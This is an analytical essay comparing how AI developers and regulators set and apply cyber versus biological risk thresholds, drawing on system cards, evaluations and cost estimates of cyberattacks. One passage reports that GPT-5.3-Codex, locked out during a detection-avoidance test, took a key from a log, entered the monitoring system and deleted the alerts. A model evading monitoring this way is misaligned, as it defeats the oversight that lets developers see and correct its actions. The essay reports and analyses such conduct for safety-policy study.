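The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating, but it also recommended harder cyber tests and faster work on cyber safeguards. It asked OpenAI to keep ensuring that outside tests drew out enough of its models' abilities, and suggested exploring whether cyber harm could arise in ways other than the two in the framework. The group evidently doubted how much the tests could rule out.

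### December 2025: planning for High, rating below it

On December 10 OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cyber. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites a rise in capture-the-flag (CTF) scores from 27 to 76 percent in three months and says the company expected the trend to continue.

OpenAI was promising to prepare and had not yet applied the High rating. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* quotes Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future, who warned against overhyping the danger. He saw attackers making more interesting use of AI but thought that organizations with good security practices could still cope.

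In the same post, OpenAI described High differently than in its framework. It said a High model could either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion is arguably stricter than the framework's, which covers useful flaws in general. The second is looser because it requires only assistance rather than automation, and so resembles the biological threshold.

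Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High, using the framework's original wording. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the model had the best CTF results so far and also improved on CVE-Bench, but was still not consistent enough for a High rating. It passed 8 of 11 cyber range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Whether consistency deserves this much weight depends on the kind of attack. Inside a company's network, a clumsy attempt can set off an alarm and end the operation. But an attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail repeatedly without being noticed. Repeated attempts were also cheap. Irregular calculated that a success cost an average of $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws and $32.80 for simulated network attacks, including the cost of failed attempts. At those prices, an unreliable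 model could still be very useful for finding flaws, which is one of the two routes to High in OpenAI's framework.

Irregular also found that GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks in which the model must plan, choose between branches and recover when something goes wrong. This result supports OpenAI's rating for whole attacks but is much weaker evidence about the model's ability to find flaws.

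### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex passes every test

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls them "canary thresholds", meaning that passing them is an early sign that a model may be dangerous. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

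The table below shows the published results of OpenAI's cyber tests. The cyber range column uses the 15 scenarios of February 2026 because OpenAI kept adding scenarios, so its earlier percentages are not comparable.

| Model | Release | CTFs solved | CVE-Bench | Cyber range scenarios passed | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% | not given | not given | Below High |
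| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 76% | 80% | 9 of 15 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | above 76% | 87% | 8 of 15 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | High |

OpenAI treated all four models as High in biology.

The ratings roughly indicate OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds. On CTFs, 76 percent was too low. GPT-5.3-Codex passed with the same score as December's GPT-5.2-Codex, so the earlier model had probably passed too. On CVE-Bench, 87 percent was too low in December and 90 percent was enough in February. If OpenAI did not change the threshold between the two releases, it was between those scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models differed by about three successes in 102 attempts. Chance could easily produce such a difference, and OpenAI itself described the two results as comparable.

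The cyber ranges provide better evidence of a change. GPT-5.3-Codex passed four more scenarios than its predecessor, although a pass required only one success in 16 attempts. In one scenario, it controlled a compromised machine over an unreliable connection, which no earlier model had done. In another, it detected without being told that a server was running a modified program, found a copy and reverse-engineered it to break in. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed.

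It also found weaknesses in the tests. In a scenario about avoiding detection, the model set off too many alarms and was locked out. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this to be possible, and after it closed the gap, the model failed the scenario. The model also failed two other scenarios, one of which required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic.

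Irregular saw much less of a change. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex appears "materially similar" to GPT-5.2-Codex and to GPT-5.2, the general-purpose model of the same generation. These are the average success rates that OpenAI published from Irregular's tests:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
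| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex with different software from the other two, so small differences between their results are unreliable. But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every scenario in CyScenarioBench. Irregular described the High rating as a conservative choice.

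Irregular's other findings suggest that OpenAI more likely raised the rating too late than too early. Irregular judged that GPT-5.3-Codex, like both GPT-5.2 models, gave a notable boost to moderately skilled attackers and helped ease bottlenecks, especially in finding and exploiting flaws. In November it had found limited assistance. By Irregular's findings, then, the important step came in December, with models that OpenAI kept below High. If OpenAI could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, it is hard to see how it could have confidently ruled it out for GPT-5.2-Codex seven weeks earlier, when the main published argument against a High rating was a few failed attempts on CVE-Bench.

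OpenAI's caution in February soon looked sensible. In March it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, and treated it as High in cyber for the same stated reason. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed one fewer cyber range scenario than GPT-5.3-Codex but solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

### Almost the same words, for different reasons

OpenAI explained the two precautionary decisions in similar language. In July 2025 it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a "precautionary approach". In February 2026 it used both phrases again for cyber, and added that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, saying that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in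 Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

OpenAI rated its models High in biology because they were close to the threshold and still improving, even though the agent had scored below expert level on two of its tests. It rated a model High in cyber only after the model had passed all three tests. Both decisions were precautionary, since OpenAI had not established High capability in either area, but it required much more evidence of capability in cyber before taking the precaution.

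In February 2026 OpenAI's models still scored below the median expert on the faulty-protocol questions, and OpenAI continued to treat them as High in biology. ChatGPT agent would have stayed below High if OpenAI had applied its cyber rule to biology, with expert scores as the bars. If OpenAI had instead applied its biology reasoning to cyber, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been a strong candidate for a High rating in November 2025. OpenAI called that model very capable, had seen CTF scores almost triple in three months, and expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". A High rating then would have started stricter cyber safeguards eleven weeks earlier.

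There is a reasonable argument for holding cyber tests to a higher standard. OpenAI can let a model attack a simulated network and watch whether it succeeds, but it can't safely let a novice try to make a pathogen. A model's failure on a cyber test should therefore be better evidence of safety than a poor score on a written biology test. How much better depends on whether the test brings out everything the model can do. OpenAI warned in July 2025 that better tools could raise its cyber scores substantially. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, looked far stronger than GPT-5 when OpenAI tested it with compaction, but no stronger when Irregular tested it without full use of compaction.

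## Google, Meta, xAI and the first laws: how general the difference was

Anthropic was unusual in having no cyber threshold in 2025. METR lists nine companies with capability thresholds, and all but Anthropic and xAI had one for cyber. But a company with thresholds for both cyber and biology could still act on them differently. Google is the best test of this because its first cyber warning came before its first biological one.

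### Google's two warnings

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). In the April 16 version of the model card, Google promised only that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. The cyber warning appears in the May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), so people had been using the model for weeks before they could read the warning.

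Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Below each one, it sets an alert threshold as an early warning. The alert threshold is low enough that, if a model stays under it, Google can assume no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

Google had two critical levels for cyber. A model would reach the first if it drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations, for example by automating them. It would reach the second, called Cyber Uplift Level 1, if its help cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1.

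The main test had 48 challenges in four skills: reconnaissance, writing attack tools, using them, and staying hidden. The March version of the model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which were meant for experienced professionals. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level but that a revision in the next few months might reach it. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The model card describes no new safeguard specifically for cyber.

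Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google found that the model gave more detailed and accurate answers than earlier models, but the answers did not consistently or completely get an attacker through the hardest stages.

Google used different baselines for the two critical levels. For CBRN, it compared a person using the model with a person using no generative AI. For Cyber Uplift Level 1, it compared the model with the AI tools of 2024. The cyber level was harder to reach because Google counted only help beyond what AI already gave hackers in 2024, whereas for CBRN it counted all the help that a model gave with a weapon.

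Google issued the CBRN warning on August 1, in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses at once. Eight experts from Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with it, and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. This exercise and the model's general ability were Google's main reasons for the warning. On the standard open-ended questions, Google found the same weakness it had reported in May, when it judged Gemini 2.5 Pro below the critical level. This time, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached that level, and took "a precautionary approach".

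Google launched Deep Think with several protections against CBRN misuse:

- measures to block dangerous answers, along with limits on how much people could use the model
- automated monitoring, with human reviewers who included CBRN specialists
- restrictions on abusive accounts
- continual attempts by testers to break the protections.

Google also prepared a safety case, which is a structured argument that the protections dealt with the risks it had found. An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch.

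On cyber risk, Google wrote only that it was still testing more often and had deployed mitigations, which it did not describe. The monitoring built for CBRN may also have caught some hackers, but Google did not claim that it did. On the published evidence, the cyber warning did not lead to comparable safeguards, even though it came about three months earlier.

The evidence on Google is thin. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticizes Google for disclosing almost nothing about its safeguards, not even whether it used classifiers to block harmful answers. Google may have done more about cyber risk than it disclosed.

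Google also had a better reason to be confident about cyber. Deep Think solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges, even with 50 attempts at each, and outside testers' early results showed similar cyber abilities to those of previous models. Google could therefore rule out the critical level for cyber while remaining unsure about CBRN. OpenAI had been in a similar position with ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

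### Gemini 3 Pro: precaution in both fields

In September 2025 Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The new version redefined both critical levels in terms of additional expected harm "at severe scale" and dropped the requirement that attacks become ten times cheaper. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, describes a rule-out standard for every field.

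Under the new framework, cyber became the more pressing of the two dangers. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyber but not for CBRN. Google had also concluded by then that Deep Think had not reached the critical level for CBRN after all. Gemini 3 Pro was at least as good at biology as Deep Think, scoring higher on a set of laboratory questions and about the same on virology. But Google was now judging the harm it expected in the real world, whereas it had previously focused on what the model could do.

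Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, although Google gave it better tools and more steps per attempt. In the spring, Google had described these challenges as representative of real-world difficulty and had cited the earlier model's failures on them as a reason to place it below the critical level. Google could no longer make that argument, so it relied on 13 new challenges that simulated complete multi-stage attacks, none of which Gemini 3 Pro could finish.

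Google had commissioned the new challenges because it expected the old ones to become too easy, which is good practice. But a model could fail all 13 and still do most of the work for a human team, a weakness the challenges share with OpenAI's three-skill test. Google itself wrote that even partially automating the key skills could reduce the resources needed for sophisticated attacks.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro with precautionary safeguards for both cyber and CBRN, without waiting for the model to reach the critical level. These included request filters and training to avoid harmful answers. For cyber, the model would still analyze publicly known exploits and discuss defensive coding. It would also answer general questions about attack methods if they named no target and the information was easy to find online.

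By November 2025, Google was a partial exception to the pattern. It was taking precautions against cyber risk while OpenAI still rated its own models below High, but it had been slower and less specific about cyber than about CBRN. According to ConductAtlas' archived copy of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which includes commentary, the cyber alert still applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that model also remained below the critical level.

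### Meta's equal rules

Meta's February 2025 framework covers only two fields, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, which Meta considered the most urgent (Meta, 2025). The same rules apply to both. If a model gives significant uplift toward one of the listed attack scenarios, Meta rates it High and does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. Meta stops development if an attack scenario would be impossible without the model and the company cannot reduce the risk.

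The scenarios themselves differ in the same way as OpenAI's thresholds. All three cyber outcomes involve automation:

- breaking into a well-protected corporate network
- finding and exploiting serious flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them
- running large-scale scams from the first contact with a victim to the movement of the money.

For the network attack and the software flaws, the model would also have to be fast or much cheaper than black-market services, and for scams it would have to be much cheaper. In biology, Meta worried about a model helping people, such as a small, low-skilled group learning to carry out complex laboratory work. The High rating narrows this difference between cyber and biology, because a model can reach it by giving significant help toward an automated attack without being able to complete one.

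Meta also said it intended to keep releasing models openly, which would let anyone download the weights and run them without Meta's safeguards or oversight. Filters and monitoring like Google's would therefore do little to limit either cyber or biological risk, so Meta's most important decision is whether to release a model at all.

Meta's framework doesn't rate individual models, so it is evidence that the company's rules treated cyber and biological risk equally, but not that Meta did so in practice. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still covers both risks and adds loss of control.

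### xAI: filters for biology, refusals for cyber

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company published a model card and a risk management framework on August 20.

In its framework, xAI (2025) defined catastrophe the same way for both fields, as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, whether from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. But it set out much more specific protections for biology and chemistry than for cyber. With outside experts, xAI had identified five critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, such as planning, evading supply controls and acquiring materials. It used filters to block detailed help with those steps. Before release, a model had to answer fewer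 than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This limit measures how well the safeguards work, so it is not a capability threshold of the kind other companies use.

xAI had no equivalent limit for cyber and was still trying to identify critical steps that it could enforce. Meanwhile, it relied on its basic refusal policy, which required models to decline requests that showed clear criminal intent. That policy offers little protection against attackers who hide their intent or pose as security staff.

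xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives three reasons for the difference. Biological weapons could do the most harm. It is much harder in cyber than in biology to find topics that help only attackers. And the models were still well below human professionals at carrying out complete cyberattacks. In terms of the break-even rule, the first two reasons affect the harm (L) and the cost of safeguards (C), and the third concerns the chance that the model is dangerous (p).

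The consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent on the text questions of a virology test, more than three times the average for human experts. It solved 43 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a public cyber test that Anthropic also used. The gap was smaller on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that used the same format for both fields, where the model scored 87 percent in biology and 79 percent in cyber.

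xAI's argument about human professionals does not compare like with like. It judged biology largely by answers to written questions, but cyber by the ability to complete a whole attack. Grok 4 could beat virologists on a written test without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. If xAI had demanded evidence of complete operations in both fields, its case for biology filters would have been weaker. If it had judged both by expert knowledge, its case for leaving cyber to refusals would have been weaker.

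Critics doubted xAI's protections even in biology. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that xAI did not explain what its filters were or how well they worked. Another critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk. By April 2026 xAI was assessing CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks under a newer framework, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

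### The European code and the California law

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria.

The Code specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, "cyber offence", loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the passages that METR quotes, the CBRN and cyber entries both cover models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the damage they can do, so helping a human attacker counts under both. The cyber entry is narrower in one respect, since it concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, while the CBRN entry also includes accidents.

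A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers for every listed risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised only "ongoing assessment" for cyber, which would not meet this requirement. But the requirement does not by itself oblige a company to set its tiers for cyber and biology at comparable levels of danger.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets a narrower test for cyberattacks than for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain conduct by the model. Providing "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon qualifies, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight,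 intervention, or supervision". An analysis for the California State Assembly also lists a third kind of conduct, evading the control of the model's developer or user.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a software flaw and write an exploit, then directs an attack that does $2 billion in damage. Because people supervised the attack, the cyber part of the definition would not cover it, however much the model helped. If the same gang got expert-level help from the model with a chemical weapon that seriously injured 60 people, that would count. The single-incident rule also excludes thousands of small attacks that add up to billions of dollars in damage.

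The requirement of no human oversight is hard to justify as a way to exclude ordinary hacking, because the law's minimums for deaths and damage already do that. The requirement also makes the law narrower than several companies' own policies, although a press release from California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, describes it as codifying developers' voluntary commitments. Microsoft's policy, for example, sets a cyber threshold for models that meaningfully help attackers of low to medium skill, even if the model doesn't act alone.

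The practical effect may be limited. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and companies can include attacks directed by people even though the definition doesn't require it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company could therefore face penalties for breaking a promise to do more on cyber, but it can instead promise only the minimum and leave out most of the ways people might use its models to hack.

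### Five developers compared

In this table, a warning is a developer's public indication that a model had reached, or might soon reach, a level of concern.

| Developer | Cyber threshold in 2025 | First cyber warning | First biology warning | Safeguards applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None under its policy | By May 2025 | Stricter for CBRN from May 2025; ordinary for cyber |
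| OpenAI | Yes | November 2025 | By July 2025 | Stricter for biology from July 2025 and for cyber from February 2026 |
| Google | Yes | By May 2025 | August 2025 | Detailed CBRN protections in August 2025, with unspecified ones for cyber; precautionary safeguards for both in November |
| Meta | Yes | None in its framework | None in its framework | Same rules for both; the framework does not cover individual models |
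| xAI | None | None | August 2025 | Filters for biology and chemistry; basic refusals for cyber |

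## The costliest cyberattacks compared with pandemics: is the harm of one attack limited?

xAI filtered biology but not cyber partly because it believed biological weapons could do the most harm. This is a serious argument, because a company that finds an intruder can disconnect its machines, restore its data from backups and fix the flaw. The software's maker can then send the same fix to every other customer. Most victims of cyberattacks lose money and time, not their lives. But a transmissible pathogen keeps copying itself after the attacker has stopped, and nobody can recall it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes biological risks as inherently self-replicating and as favoring the attacker.

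The difference also affects how much harm a mistake can do. If a developer's cyber safeguards are too weak, a first wave of attacks might reveal the problem while most of the damage is still avoidable, whereas the first clear sign that its biological safeguards are too weak could be a pandemic.

### Losses so far

The most expensive cyberattacks on record are probably WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) released in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research non-profit GovAI, estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. NotPetya halted the shipping company Maersk for a week, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The cost estimates are rough. Another GovAI report by the same researchers and a colleague, *Global Cybercrime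 Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), puts WannaCry's cost as high as $10 billion.

More recent attacks have also cost billions. In February 2024 criminals used ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, against Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, reported that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year, not counting the losses of hospitals and doctors who went unpaid. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the British economy lost £1.9 billion, across more than 5,000 organizations.

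Cyberattacks have also killed people, though researchers have been able to count only a few of the deaths. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimate that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021. They studied only patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, so the full number is probably higher. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result during a 2024 attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

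COVID-19 did far more harm than NotPetya. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the pandemic to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, about 1,400 times the estimated cost of NotPetya.

A single biological event can clearly do more harm than a single cyberattack. But COVID-19 was caused by a transmissible pathogen, and a novice with a chatbot might produce something much less dangerous. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Many of the attacks that CBRN safeguards are meant to prevent would do limited harm too. The worst cyberattacks may also be getting worse. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the IMF found in 2024 that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled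 in size since 2017.

### Adding up small attacks

A limit on the harm of one attack does not limit the harm of many. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that the average attack a large company has to remedy does single to double-digit millions of dollars of damage. The table combines a figure of $10 million per attack with Anthropic's yearly total of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and shows what a 10 percent increase would mean:

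| Yearly cost | Number of attacks | Extra attacks | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| $500 billion | 50,000 | 5,000 | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion |

On these figures, a 10 percent increase would add as much damage each year as one to ten attacks the size of NotPetya, even if no single attack were exceptionally large.

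The attack counts are only illustrative, because the yearly total includes much more than attacks on large companies. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, then made their own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on security. They estimated a cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes about $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, $200 billion in losses for individuals, and $100 billion in extra spending on defense.

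Much of the money individuals lose is lost to fraud, which may not involve hacking. A 10 percent increase in business losses alone would add $20 billion. But Lukosiute and colleagues left out business interruption, stolen designs and deaths because they are hard to measure, so their figures would exclude most of what Jaguar Land Rover lost while its factories were shut down.

The added harm from a fairly modest increase in cybercrime would come close to the companies' own definitions of catastrophe. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20 percent increase adds $100 billion a year and a 40 percent increase adds $200 billion. The larger increase would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, if it counts yearly totals. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that attackers could cause a 20 percent increase just by using existing methods more efficiently. They also expect AI to help defenders,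 and leave open whether the net effect will be harmful.

They add that the data are too poor to show such an increase directly. This weakens the argument that developers can learn from early mistakes in cyber. If nobody knows whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, a model could add tens of billions of dollars to the total without anyone being able to prove it. A developer that waits for visible damage could therefore be very late in tightening its safeguards.

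*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects the views of 272 experts, including two who judged the harm of AI cyberattacks differently in anonymous comments. One thought that attacks involving AI already cost far more than the study's catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. The other compared AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, which do great damage but from which a prepared society can likely recover. Both could be right, since a company can recover from an attack and still have lost money.

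### One flaw in many systems

Attacks can also do a lot of harm at once when many organizations depend on the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a news article about a study that put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. This was an accident, and CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update, but the fault spread through the same kind of channel that software makers use to send out repairs.

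An attacker would try to make such a failure last. Halstead and Righetti studied how AI could help people build worms that destroy or lock data. They think the hardest step is developing an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything, and gives the attacker a high level of control. Events in 2017 support this. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

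Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion each.

To estimate how much AI would add, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting, in rounds of 17 to 21 respondents between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents read a draft of the report and then considered two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents had to assume that anyone could download the models and run them without safeguards.

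The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage was about three times as high in the second scenario as in the first. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti also built a simple risk model based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm, and the damage it would do. The model, which counted only the first major worm, estimated a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

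These numbers are rough guides at best. The survey sample was small, and everyone in it had just read a report arguing that worms were a serious danger. The scenario is also worse than the release of a model like Claude Opus 4 because it assumes that people can freely download the model, whereas Anthropic runs Claude Opus 4 on servers it controls and can monitor. Even so, the estimates from both the survey and the risk model are at least billions of dollars in extra damage a year.

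Patching may also become less effective against worms. NotPetya spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed an available patch. Scientific American reported in 2026 that researchers had since built an AI-powered worm, in an isolated virtual environment, that can learn as it goes and does not depend on any single weakness, so patching one flaw would not stop it. Some shared weaknesses are also slow to fix, which is one reason to take seriously the flaws in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

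### Power, water and hospitals

A long blackout could kill many people, so attacks on infrastructure seem the most likely way for a cyberattack to rival a pandemic. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

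GovAI considered two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a chain of failures and preventing power from being restored. Neither depends on a single difficult technical step that a model could supply, the way a worm might depend on an elite exploit. Attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. A model that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but they have reason to fear retaliation.

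This analysis supports the view that harm is limited, at least for the most extreme attacks on the grid. In a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's, described by the Council on Foreign Relations, attackers needed to disable only 10 percent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. But causing a blackout is easier than keeping the power off for a week. GovAI also thinks grid attacks costing $10 billion look easier to carry out and may be a more useful basis for a threshold.

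Actual attacks have been much smaller. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, though a senior energy official warned that the danger was increasing. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, describes how Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days later that year. The plant was minor and the damage slight, but the intrusion was relatively unsophisticated. Water plants in 12 American states were also attacked at about the same time.

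Health care is a more immediate worry, because attackers can put patients at risk without keeping a whole region offline. In a March 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 percent of responding hospitals said the Change Healthcare attack had directly affected patient care. When ransomware shuts down one hospital's systems, ambulances can go to another hospital. An attack on a supplier that many hospitals share removes some of that spare capacity, so past death counts may understate how many people a larger attack would kill. Still, past attacks give no evidence that deaths would reach the millions.

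### Attempts to set thresholds in numbers

If harm can come from many small attacks as well as a few large ones, a developer needs a way to estimate the total harm. Estimates of how likely an organization is to suffer a cyber loss remain largely qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a better method in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

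Jackson and colleagues criticized AI companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no lines, for using vague words such as "meaningful", and for often failing to define what a model's help should be compared with. They also thought companies focused too much on new and spectacular attacks, and so might miss how AI affects common ones. OpenAI's 2023 framework had suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this test, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

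They proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that lead to an outcome, with a probability attached to each. Arrows show which factors affect which others, so new evidence about one factor changes the estimates for everything that depends on it. They illustrated the idea with phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into opening something harmful.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose that 80 percent of phishing emails are well written, that filters let 10 percent of all phishing emails through, and that employees open 30 percent of the well-written ones they receive but only 10 percent of the clumsy ones. The chance that any one email succeeds is then:

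0.1 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.026

If a new model makes every email well written, the chance rises to 0.03, an increase of about 15 percent. A developer could multiply the new chance by the number of emails and the average loss to get a yearly cost, and set its threshold at that amount.

Jackson and colleagues did not produce a usable threshold. They had little or no data on incidents involving AI, no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities, and no agreed definition of an intolerable risk, which they regarded as a question for society rather than for statistics. Yet they considered cyber better suited to this method than other AI risks, because companies and researchers have collected a lot of data on ordinary attacks. On that view, developers could have begun to estimate cyber harm in numbers.

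Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success, and the damage from each successful attack, first without AI and then with the best AI of the time. Expected yearly losses were higher with AI in seven of the nine cases.

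But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the estimates came only from language models standing in for experts. In the ransomware case, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the models', in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

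In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a similar calculation to Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic developed in 2026. They found that keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release would give them. That implies a public release would cause roughly $67 billion a year of extra harm. The result depends heavily on their own guesses about attackers and safeguards, and they present it as an illustration. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to produce a number.

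### Worst cases and expected harm

For biology, L in the break-even rule is the cost of a pandemic multiplied by how much the model raises the chance of one. The argument from limited harm compares the worst cases, so it leaves out this increase in probability.

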